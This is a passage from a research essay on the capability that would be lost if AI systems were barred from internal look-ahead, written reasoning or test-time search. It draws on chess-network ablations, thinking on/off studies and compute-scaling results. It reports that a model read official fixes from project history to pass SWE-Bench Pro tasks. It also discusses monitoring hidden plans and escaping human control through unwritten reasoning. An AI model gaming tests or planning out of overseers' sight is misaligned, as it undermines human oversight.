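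In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes ahead. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they activated a feature for an unrelated word, the model often wrote a sensible line that led up to that word.

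The model chose the rhyme word first and picked the earlier words to fit it, which is look-ahead within ordinary text generation. With two rhymes active at once, it may also have compared alternatives, but the experiment doesn't show how it chose between them. A model that couldn't look ahead like this would probably write worse verse, but it wouldn't necessarily be worse at programming or arithmetic, which may depend on other mechanisms. Jenner told Filan that the signs of look-ahead in chess are unusually clean and that planning in a language model might look quite different.

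### What removing look-ahead costs

Ablations, experiments that disable parts of a network, are the closest anyone has come to measuring how much capability a network would lose under a ban on internal search. Researchers remove only a component that seems to carry information about future moves and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

| Network and positions | What the researchers disabled | Effect |
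|---|---|---|
| Leela, selected puzzles | One connection in L12H12 | Log odds of the winning move fall by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Leela, selected puzzles with longer lines | Information leaving the 3rd move's destination, in heads for the piece that moves | Log odds fall by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |
| Leela, forgotten puzzles with clear look-ahead and the right move on top just before the last layer | One connection in L12H12 | The right move loses first place in 30% of puzzles |

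The figures are hard to convert into playing strength. A fall of 1.5 in the log odds turns a probability of 50% into 18%, but it turns 95% into 81%, where the network would still play the right move. The first two rows therefore don't show how many puzzles Leela would get wrong. The third row counts changed choices, but only for puzzles that Leela was going to get wrong anyway. None of these studies reports an Elo rating for a network with its look-ahead disabled.

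The positions are also unrepresentative. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela solves and a weak network doesn't, so the average effect in ordinary play is probably much smaller. A small average effect could still matter, because one mistake can lose a game of chess, as often happened when Ruoss and colleagues' network played bots. If look-ahead mattered for only one move in 40, a player without it would still face about one such move in a 40-move game.

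Ablations can underestimate how much capability a network loses without internal search, because networks often have several components that do similar work. In BT4's checkmate position, Lin and colleagues found three features in different layers that helped carry the information that a bishop guarded the queen's target square. Cutting the connections they relied on reduced the probability of checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Pushing the features strongly in the opposite direction reduced it to 0.7%, but this misleads the network, so it exaggerates what the network would lose without them. Similarly, blocking L12H12 leaves Leela's other look-ahead heads working, including one that Cruz found was more active in positions without a checkmate.

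They can also overestimate it, because the network's later layers learned to rely on the information that was removed and had no chance to adapt. A network trained under the ban from the start could use the same capacity for more patterns, or find another way to the answer.

Cutting layers out of a trained network is evidently a poor guide to how well a network trained with fewer layers can play. When Sandmann and colleagues stopped Leela after 8 of its 15 layers, its tournament rating fell from 2,268 to 1,028. Yet the 136M transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained with only 8 layers reached 2,259 on a closely related scale. The figures aren't fully comparable, because that network learned from different data and looked one move ahead by comparing every legal move. But this look-ahead was worth at most about 250 points in their tests, which leaves most of the difference unexplained.

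The same could be true of look-ahead. A better experiment would train two networks with equal compute, suppress look-ahead in one throughout training, and have them play each other. But training would reward the restricted network for any look-ahead it could develop elsewhere in the network. If it played nearly as well as the other, researchers would have to find out whether it was still looking ahead.

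### Why nobody can certify that a network doesn't search

Current methods can provide evidence that a network looks ahead, but they can't rule out lookahead. A probe only finds what it was trained to find, in the form the researchers expected. Jenner and colleagues guessed correctly that Leela would store future moves on the squares involved. If Leela had stored them in another form, the same probe might have found nothing. Different methods also miss different things. Cruz found no significant direct role for the opponent's moves in his patching experiments, but he could read those moves from the activations with probes.

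The Sokoban studies show how easily researchers can fail to find search inside a network. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues examined a network that plays Sokoban, a game with simple rules, and found no convincing signs of search. Only a closer study of the weights in 2025 revealed something like backtracking. That network has 1.29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The language models that a developer would need to certify are thousands of times larger, and nobody knows in advance what form their plans would take.

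A network may also look ahead only in some situations. When Filan asked whether Leela stops looking ahead in the puzzles where the experiments find no effect, Jenner said it was hard to know. He guessed that some look-ahead always happens but has little influence when simpler patterns already give the answer. A certificate would have to cover every situation the network could meet, including ones no tester thought of. Testers can't rely on the network's answers either, since Leela's look-ahead also works in puzzles it gets wrong.

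Even with perfect tools, a tester would need a definition of search. If patterns and search lie on a spectrum, someone has to decide how general a mechanism can be before the ban applies to it. A strict limit would rule out much of what makes Leela good at tactics, but a loose one might allow the backtracking in the Sokoban network.

Look-ahead doesn't prove that a network has a dangerous goal, either. A mesa-optimizer also needs an explicit internal objective. Jenner thought it quite unlikely that Leela has an explicit objective that one could replace to make the same machinery pursue something else. A network can use chess-specific rules to work out the consequences of a rook move without representing winning as a goal. Jenner wrote that his results couldn't show whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing something that tends to go along with winning.

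A ban on all look-ahead could therefore make a network like Leela weaker without removing any learned goal. Another commenter on Jenner's post suggested using look-ahead for safety. If researchers could read the future actions that a system's current choice depends on, they might notice a harmful plan before the system carried it out, whether or not it had an explicit goal. This would avoid the loss of capability, but Jenner doubted that it would transfer easily from chess. He knew which future moves to look for because stronger engines had already found the best line, but for a general system there might be no examples where anyone knows for certain why it acted as it did.

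## Language-model experiments: extended reasoning switched on and off

Researchers can't yet switch off the planning that a language model may do inside a forward pass, but they can stop the model from writing intermediate steps before it answers. Comparing its answers with and without those steps shows the effect of banning extended reasoning. The ban leaves the forward pass with all its layers and any internal search it contains.

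The standard early comparison of answers with and without written reasoning is *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024), which pooled results from more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 datasets. Written reasoning helped a lot with mathematics and formal logic and much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Most developers had not yet begun training models to reason at length when these tests were run.

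### Gains and losses by type of task

Many newer models have a setting that turns extended reasoning on or off, so researchers can test the same weights both ways. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models on yes/no questions, multiple-choice questions and free-response mathematics problems. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied theory of mind, the ability to infer what other people believe or want. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested character-level tasks such as recognizing palindromes, which are awkward for language models because the models read text as tokens instead of letters.

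Other comparisons are less direct. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, asked 14 ordinary vision-language models to answer questions about images either immediately or step by step. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 models reasoned. For code and number puzzles, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports only the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought).

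| Task | Models | Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Visible working against a forced immediate answer | +51 |
| Mathematics with images | Vision-language models | Step by step against direct | +6.1 |
| Science with images | Vision-language models | Step by step against direct | +2.9 |
| Logic and algorithms with images | Vision-language models | Step by step against direct | Larger models often gain, smaller ones often lose |
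| Programming contests | GPT-6 Astra | No reasoning only | Unknown (79% without) |
| Sudoku | GPT-6 Astra | No reasoning only | Unknown (31% without) |
| Multi-hop factual questions | GPT-5, gpt-oss-20b | Medium against low effort | +3 to +5 |
| Factual recall | o4-mini | High against low effort | About 0 |
| Locating objects in images | Vision-language models | Step by step against direct | −4.6 |
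| Counting objects in images | Vision-language models | Step by step against direct | −4.8 |
| Nested beliefs (HiToM) | Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-32B | Thinking on against off | −7.7 / +9.4 |
| Beliefs in conversations (ToMATO) | Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-32B | Thinking on against off | −5.7 / −1.8 |
| Mixed mental states (ToMBench) | Qwen3-8B / Qwen3-32B | Thinking on against off | +5.5 / +2.1 |
| Palindromes | Qwen3.6-27B | Thinking on against off | −6.6 |

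The results broadly agree with those of Sprague and colleagues. Mathematics gains most from extended reasoning, but the 51-point difference overstates the gain because forcing an immediate answer also harms the models in other ways.

Astra's scores without reasoning suggest where else performance would drop. It got 100% on arithmetic and 97% on school-level word problems, but only 31% on Sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a similar number puzzle. People usually solve such puzzles by trying a number and backtracking if it leads to a contradiction, so a model may need search to solve them. The programming score is harder to interpret because the model makes many forward passes while writing the program and can work some things out along the way.

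Longer reasoning adds little to factual recall. When o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed on any of three sets of factual questions. Zhao and colleagues explain that if a fact can't be inferred from anything else, further computation can't supply it to a model that hasn't stored it in its weights. Longer reasoning can also increase errors by making a model more likely to guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of wrong answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b rose by 25 percentage points at higher reasoning effort. About 95% of the new errors were on questions where the model had previously abstained. In one example, it started with a tentative date, invented supporting details and ended with a fairly confident wrong answer.

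Even the lowest setting in these tests allowed some reasoning, so they don't show that recall needs none. Zhao and colleagues note that turning reasoning on can still help. More reasoning effort helped a little on the multi-hop questions in the table, where the model has to combine several facts.

Jin and colleagues found that in vision tasks, models attend more to their own text and less to the image as the chain of thought gets longer. The models also rarely recheck the image. In logic problems with images, more than 80% of the errors came from faulty reasoning about what the image showed. Banning written reasoning would probably reduce performance only slightly on tasks that mainly require looking.

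The theory-of-mind results are mixed, and some of the apparent harm from extended reasoning may come from how Gong and colleagues ran the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% at the lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at the highest on HiToM, which tests nested beliefs such as what Anna thinks Ben believes. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning backfires on hard social questions, but they limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens. The errors of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, peaked at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English. Some of these responses may have hit the limit before the model answered.

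The same problem affects another of their findings. Stopping Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens and making it answer raised its HiToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%, compared with 55.8% with thinking off. The early stop might have prevented harmful overthinking or simply left room for an answer. Either way, banning reasoning would have lowered the score by about 15 points compared with capping it.

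On the hardest HiToM questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with thinking off. The totals are fairly close, at 107 with thinking on and 97 with it off, but the model often got different questions right in each mode. Choosing the better mode for each question would have given 146 correct answers. Some of the difference in which questions it got right is probably luck, since the questions are multiple choice.

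Thinking also lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score on recognizing palindromes, from 95.2% when it answered directly to 88.6%. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B on the tasks it already did well. In the hardest task in Larni and colleagues' set, the model has to return the text between two numbered character positions in a long document. No model got more than 6.75% of these right with four worked examples, even with thinking on, although a ten-line program could do the task perfectly. Poor performance without written reasoning therefore doesn't always mean that reasoning would help.

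### Answers that keep reasoning after the switch is off

A model with its thinking mode turned off often reasons in its visible answer instead, which undermines many comparisons of this kind. In mathematics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 99.9% of its responses. The score with thinking off then reflects shorter reasoning rather than no reasoning, so comparing it with the score from the full thinking mode underestimates what reasoning adds.

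Lei and colleagues call this tendency thinking inertia. They had GPT-5.5 read the text before each answer and judge whether it contained at least one step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five human annotators checked a sample and agreed with GPT-5.5's judgments 98.8% of the time on average. With thinking off, models wrote at least one step of inference before about 5% of yes/no answers, 46% of multiple-choice answers and nearly 100% of mathematics answers.

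They then tried two ways of stopping the reasoning. One told the model to give the final answer "directly without any reasoning". The other, called prefilling, started the model's response with "The answer is" and an open answer box, so the model had to continue from there. The table shows the average accuracy of the four models that took all three tests.

| Setting | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Mathematics |
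|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Thinking off, with the instruction | 83.9% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Thinking off, with prefilling | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

The yes/no column shows that prefilling lowers accuracy for reasons other than lost reasoning. Models hardly reasoned on these questions to begin with, and the instruction removed nearly all the remaining reasoning without lowering accuracy, but prefilling lowered accuracy by nine points. Their training data probably contains few responses that start this way, and some models left the box empty or put their working inside it. Lei and colleagues also scored only the first boxed answer, so a model that corrected itself afterwards got no credit.

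The 51-point loss in mathematics therefore overestimates what written reasoning contributes beyond an immediate answer. The 12-point loss under the instruction is an underestimate, because 62% of the mathematics responses across the models still contained some inference. The instruction worked much better for multiple choice, where it cut the share of responses with visible inference from 46% to 5%, and accuracy fell by 5 points.

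Even these estimates leave out any further gain from the full thinking mode, because the comparison starts with thinking off. They also come from models trained to work through problems in writing. A developer who knew a ban was coming could train a model to answer directly from the start, and that model would probably lose less. The experiments that disable look-ahead inside a trained chess network have the same problem.

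The form of the question matters too. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote each as a yes/no question about a proposed answer and as an open question with no options. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B scored 77.8% on the multiple-choice questions, 78.9% on the yes/no questions and 52.6% on the open ones. The yes/no score is less impressive than the multiple-choice score because guessing gets half the yes/no questions right. But the model also wrote out reasoning in only 37% of its yes/no answers, compared with 87% for multiple choice and 90% for open questions. Answering directly is easier when the question supplies candidate answers. A system with hand-written code to propose answers might therefore lose less from a ban on written reasoning than a model that had to find the answers alone.

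### How long a task a model can do without writing anything

Percentage scores on different benchmarks don't combine into an overall measure of capability. The 50% time horizon is an alternative. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, at which a model succeeds half the time. Researchers measure or estimate how long people take on each problem, then fit a curve to the model's success rate as problems get longer. When the model has to answer without reasoning, the horizon measures how much human work it can do in a single forward pass or a very short series of them. This is the most direct available measure of what a model could do under a cap on sequential computation combined with a ban on written reasoning.

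For most models before Astra, the time horizon without reasoning seemed to be two or three minutes and to double about once a year, according to the AI researcher Subramani. *Think Fast* predicted in 2026 that it would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. Astra may already have reached 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, which reuses the tasks from *Think Fast*, gives a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour and a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone.

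These figures are uncertain because the test was too easy. The main set has 31 benchmarks with single-token answers and six with longer ones. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37, which left too few failures to fit the curve properly. The result depends heavily on how one handles these near-perfect scores.

| Method | Astra's 50% horizon without reasoning |
|---|---|
| Use the 31 single-token benchmarks as they are | 2.5 hours (from 13 minutes to no meaningful upper limit) |
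| Add ten invented benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assume Astra fails them all | 19 minutes (8 minutes to 1 hour) |
| Leave out the benchmarks where Astra's score hardly varies | 9 minutes |
| Estimate each benchmark separately and take the median of the 16 usable ones | 2 to 3 minutes |

For comparison, the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 3 minutes, with a range from under one minute to about an hour.

A commenter objected to the invented benchmarks because Astra's success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so it might well pass some tasks that take people two to four hours. He thought Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it did, the horizon would be above 8 minutes. The reply in the post was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, so a wider collection would surely include long tasks that it always fails.

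Both points have some merit, because Astra's ability depends much more on the kind of task than on its length. Its estimated horizon is 15 seconds for KenKen, a little over a minute for chess puzzles and about two and a half hours for one test of detecting sabotage by other AI systems. Astra's success rate also declines slowly as tasks get longer, which means that it is unreliable even on short tasks. Its horizon for an 80% success rate is about 1 to 1.5 minutes.

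Models that can reason and use tools manage much longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) estimates Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, at least 50 times the 19-minute estimate for Astra. But the two figures come from different models doing different tasks, and Mythos Preview could run programs and react to the results. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference comes from written reasoning.

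The gap is nevertheless so large that a general ban on written reasoning would almost certainly make models much less capable. A model limited to direct answers could still classify documents, recall facts and solve many problems that take a person several minutes, but a project of many hours usually requires intermediate results that the model can return to. Splitting the project into short pieces, with ordinary code passing results from one to the next, might recover some of the lost capability, but it would also bring back the long chain of computation that the ban was meant to remove.

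The loss from switching off reasoning also shrinks as models improve. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and Astra scored 55%. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 39% and Astra scored 77%. According to OpenAI's account of its models' depth, a cap at twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed all of this progress. This progress is less reassuring for safety. One reader of the Astra estimates worried that even four minutes' worth of unwritten thought is enough to consider how to escape human control. Another thought that 15 to 60 minutes' worth would not be enough for long-term planning if the developers were competent at monitoring.

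### Chains of facts

Questions that combine several facts test serial computation more directly, because the model needs each fact to look up the next. Some recent models can link a few facts without writing out their reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of two-step questions and 18% of three-step questions correctly this way, while Claude Opus 4 answered 17% and 5%. The Gemini figures are less certain because that model has no setting for turning reasoning off, so Redwood had to prefill its responses and count any that contained reasoning as wrong.

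Subramani wrote 24 new puzzles and tested each at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. He had suspected that Astra's mathematics results came from training on the test problems. He no longer strongly suspected this after Astra also did well on his new puzzles, though success at factual puzzles can't rule it out for mathematics. In one puzzle, the model had to count the letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, then name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, and Sol 30% of the time.

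Subramani then lengthened the chain by replacing the city with a description. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question asked about the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube. It fell to 62% when Astra also had to identify the river from the city of Ulm, and to 20% when it also had to identify Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol got no more than 4% on any of the longer versions. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

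A person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes, so Astra fails on tasks far shorter than its estimated horizon. Writing down the intermediate answers would turn one hard question into several easy ones. Banning written reasoning clearly reduces capability here, though the task, like the cup problem, involves no search.

Subramani suspects that Astra does better because it runs some of its layers more than once, which is a form of latent reasoning. Raschka, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, still calls accounts of this design "architecture rumors".

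### Chess in words

Search clearly helps in chess, and language models can write out their analysis at length, but they still play badly compared with chess engines. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, knew of no language model that had reached competition level by reasoning in words. The best reasoning model they knew of was OpenAI's o3, which won an exhibition tournament between language models in 2025. Leading models in that tournament often made illegal moves or simple blunders. In April 2026, the engine Stockfish was rated 3,652 on a standard list of chess engines.

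One of the better chess results by a general language model came from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model that plays at an estimated rating of about 1,700 by naming its next move directly, without written reasoning. Newer models have improved at direct play. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 34% of a set of chess puzzles and Astra solved 78%. However, puzzle scores can be misleading about playing strength, and there are no matching scores with reasoning on.

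Dionisopoulos and colleagues investigated what a language model has to learn before written reasoning helps in chess. They took a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained it on various kinds of chess text, and then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers reached through reasoning. Among the kinds of text were:

- positions followed only by the best move;
- positions followed by the best line of four to six moves, counting both sides, and its value;
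- a tree search by Stockfish written out in English, with bad lines rejected along the way.

Training mainly on the written-out search made the model worse. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think the English text contained too few useful moves and evaluations for its length. Training on best moves or best lines worked much better, and with a mixture based on these, the small model outperformed gpt-oss-120b, a far larger reasoning model, on several chess tests.

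The model trained on best moves often wrote reasoning that disagreed with the move it played. It had apparently learned to choose moves inside the forward pass and to write analysis that had little to do with the choice. The model trained on best lines wrote reasoning that matched its moves. The two models are about equally strong with reasoning on, but a ban on written reasoning would probably weaken the first model less than the second.

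Written search can work in chess when developers train a model for it. The specialized DeepMind model that learned to write out a search tree played much better with the tree than without it. It recorded positions and values compactly, and it had learned from large numbers of games to track the board accurately. General models more often lose track of the pieces, and searching positions that can't occur is useless. Their weakness in chess is therefore better evidence that they track the board poorly than that search has little value.

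### How much of the gain comes from search

Written reasoning often involves no search. Lei and colleagues reproduce a geometry problem in which the model has to find the area of a rectangle from its diagonal. It assigns a variable to the width, applies Pythagoras' theorem, solves for the width and multiplies, without considering another method. Sprague and colleagues found that much of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from carrying out symbolic steps accurately, which a calculator or a formal solver does better. A developer who banned written reasoning but supplied such tools could recover part of the lost capability.

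Some of the gain from reasoning doesn't depend on what the model writes. Redwood Research gave Claude Opus 4.5 competition mathematics problems followed by filler, such as a list of consecutive numbers, and required an immediate answer. The filler raised its accuracy from 45% to 51%. In a similar test, 500 filler tokens raised Astra's score from 77% to 89%. The filler probably works like the pause tokens in the theoretical results, by allowing more parallel computation. A comparison between reasoning and an immediate answer therefore measures the effect of extra computation as well as the value of the written steps.

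In other cases, a model writes down an evaluation and then ignores it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) had models estimate a figure from several conflicting sources, one of which reported mathematically impossible statistics. In trials about customer retention, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned those statistics in 15% of its reasoning traces, but in 65% of those traces it endorsed the source anyway. Such traces resemble a search evaluating a candidate, but the flaw the model found often had little effect on its choice.

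A model that writes out no reasoning may still look ahead inside its forward pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when rhyming. Astra's 78% on chess puzzles may come from stored patterns, from internal look-ahead like Leela's, or from both. Its score without reasoning includes the benefit of any internal search, so a ban that also removed that search could reduce capability more than any of the on/off comparisons suggest.

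## Scaling experiments: what more test-time compute buys

A developer could limit the length of a model's chain of thought or the number of attempts it makes, rather than ban extended reasoning or leave it unrestricted. How much capability the model loses under such a limit depends on how fast its accuracy rises with test-time compute and where it levels off.

OpenAI drew wide attention to this relationship in September 2024 with o1, its first model trained to reason at length. The company's charts showed o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rising steadily with the time it spent thinking. The time axis was logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much computation as the one before.

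### Three ways to spend more compute

A model can simply reason for longer before it answers.

A network can also write many separate answers to the same question, and a selector then picks one. The selector may be a majority vote, a second network trained to recognize correct answers, or an exact check such as running a program's tests.

A search can also start before any answer is complete. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested beam search, in which a scorer rates partial solutions to a mathematics problem. With a budget of 16 candidates and a width of four, it works as follows.

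1. The model writes 16 candidate first steps.
2. The scorer rates each of them.
3. The code keeps the best four and discards the rest.
4. The model writes four different continuations of each survivor, which makes 16 candidates again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

Beam search and sampling with a selector are both external search, because ordinary code around the model manages the candidates. A ban on external search would rule out both but still allow longer reasoning.

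Repeated sampling looks very powerful on paper. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p* and makes *k* independent attempts, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of being correct, ten attempts give an 18% chance of at least one correct answer, and 100 attempts give 87%. But only about two of the 100 answers will be right. Picking one at random works 2% of the time, the same as asking once, so nearly all the gain depends on how the answer is chosen. A majority vote succeeds only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

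An exact checker captures the full gain from extra attempts, but an imperfect one limits how accurate the accepted answers can be. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are right, and the checker accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts on average two right ones and about five wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 29% of the time. Thousands of further attempts wouldn't raise this figure, because the accepted answers would contain the same proportion of right and wrong ones.

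The formula also applies to one question at a time. If a model has a 4% chance of solving each question in half of a test and no chance on the rest, its average is still 2%, but with 100 attempts per question and a perfect checker it solves only about 49% of the test.

### A small model with search against a larger one

Snell and colleagues tested these methods with PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, on 500 high-school competition problems. To train the scorer, they had the model finish partial solutions many times and estimated from the results how likely each step was to lead to the right answer.

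With few candidates, beam search clearly did better than sampling whole solutions and picking the best. With many candidates, the advantage shrank and beam search often did worse, because a stronger search is better at finding not only right answers but also wrong ones that the scorer rates highly. Some of these wrong solutions were padded with repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. A version that looked up to three steps further before rating each candidate generally did worst for the same compute.

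The results also depended on how hard the problem was. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse as it used more compute. On the next two it consistently beat sampling, and on the hardest level no method made much progress. By choosing the best method for each level, they could match ordinary sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute. They didn't count the 2,048 attempts they used to estimate difficulty, so the reduction in practice would be smaller.

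They also trained the model to revise its own answers, which worked slightly better than making separate attempts. The revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so this method needed a selector too.

Finally, they compared the small model plus extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger that gave a single answer. This is the kind of trade that Jones measured in Hex, except that the extra training compute goes into a larger network. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes about two. A model with *M* times the parameters therefore costs *M* times as much both to train and to use. If a developer spends the same total on the small model, it can use

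*M* + 3(*M* − 1)/*R*

times its normal test-time compute, where *R* is the number of tokens it generates in its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. Snell and colleagues considered three values of *R*. With *M* at 14, the formula gives these budgets.

| Tokens generated per training token (*R*) | Test-time compute for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times normal |
| 0.79 | 63 times normal |
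| 22 | 16 times normal |

A small model with extra test-time compute generally did better than a larger model on easy and medium problems, or when the model saw little use. The larger model was usually the better use of compute on hard problems or under heavy use. A developer who gave up external search in a heavily used system could therefore lose little by training a larger model instead. The loss would be greater in a system that answers few questions, because the cost of training would be spread over fewer answers.

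The comparison may understate how well the larger model could do, because Snell and colleagues increased only its parameters, not its training data. Even a single answer to one of these problems is written out in steps, so the experiment measures what search adds to a chain of thought, not the effect of banning written reasoning.

### Effort settings in current models

Developers now let users choose how much test-time compute a model uses, through a setting usually called reasoning effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on most of their effort settings. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2026), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and changes to existing software (SWE-Bench Pro).

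| Benchmark | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 55.3% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | 82.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| Terminal-Bench | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, original | 65.9% | 61.4% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, corrected | 43.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% | 61.4% | 59.1% |

Low effort already provides most of the gain on AIME and GPQA. Capping effort at that level would lower Sol's score by three points on AIME and two on GPQA, though AIME is now too easy to show much difference among the higher settings. On Terminal-Bench, the cap would lower scores by up to nine points.

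On the Terminal-Bench tasks that Sol solved at every setting, extra high effort cost 2.5 times as much as low effort. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved at every setting, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Across all models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest on tasks that didn't need it.

Sol's drop on Terminal-Bench from the high setting to extra high is probably noise. Sol solved five new tasks at extra high but failed eight that it had solved at high. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, and when they repeated a similar test four times, such reversals occurred about as often as chance would predict.

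Sol's score on the original version of SWE-Bench Pro rose 16 points from low to extra high effort, but much of that gain seems to have come from looking up answers. The project's history could contain the official fix, and Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol scored 59.1% at both settings. The sample has only 44 tasks, so the experiment could have missed a real gain of several points.

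Turning reasoning off doesn't necessarily save money when a model takes many actions in a row as an agent. On tasks that it solved at every setting, a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort. Each call processes the whole record of the work so far, so extra calls quickly raise the cost. The agent seems to have taken more actions in place of reasoning, and a ban on written reasoning wouldn't prevent this. Like written reasoning, a chain of actions and results carries intermediate steps from one forward pass to the next.

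Models can also reason in writing when their reasoning setting is "none". Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher on AIME with reasoning off (79.7%) than at low effort (72.3%). It may have worked through the problems in its visible answers, as Lei and colleagues found other models doing.

Curves for other models also flatten, but at different points. Raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens, according to figures in *Exstill* (2026). In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT-5.5 forecast world events more accurately as its effort setting rose to high, but did not improve further at extra high. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), a study of 19 open models, found that accuracy levelled off early on school-level arithmetic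 problems and much later on competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

### Many attempts and better memory

Accuracy that levels off as a model reasons longer about one answer may keep rising if the model can try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt on five benchmarks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. They limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens, the level at which accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had peaked in earlier tests. But the models could submit up to 999 answers, and when the record of an attempt grew too long, a summary replaced the older part.

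Performance on Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench and the research-level problems of FrontierMath kept improving well beyond the usual test-time compute budgets. Scores on other benchmarks improved less. Running separate attempts in parallel helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools, and least on tasks where it has to build on changes it has already made to a computer system.

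In one version of the experiment, the models learned after each submission whether it was correct. This feedback amounts to a perfect selector, and it helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Users with an exact test for their problem could get the same benefit, but there is no such test for whether a business plan is sound. The curves with feedback therefore overstate how much a limit on attempts would reduce capability in much ordinary work.

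McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually gained more from large test-time compute budgets, solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. In tests without reasoning, however, newer models lose less performance than older ones because their direct answers have improved. As models improve, a ban could therefore reduce capability less on short problems and more on long ones.

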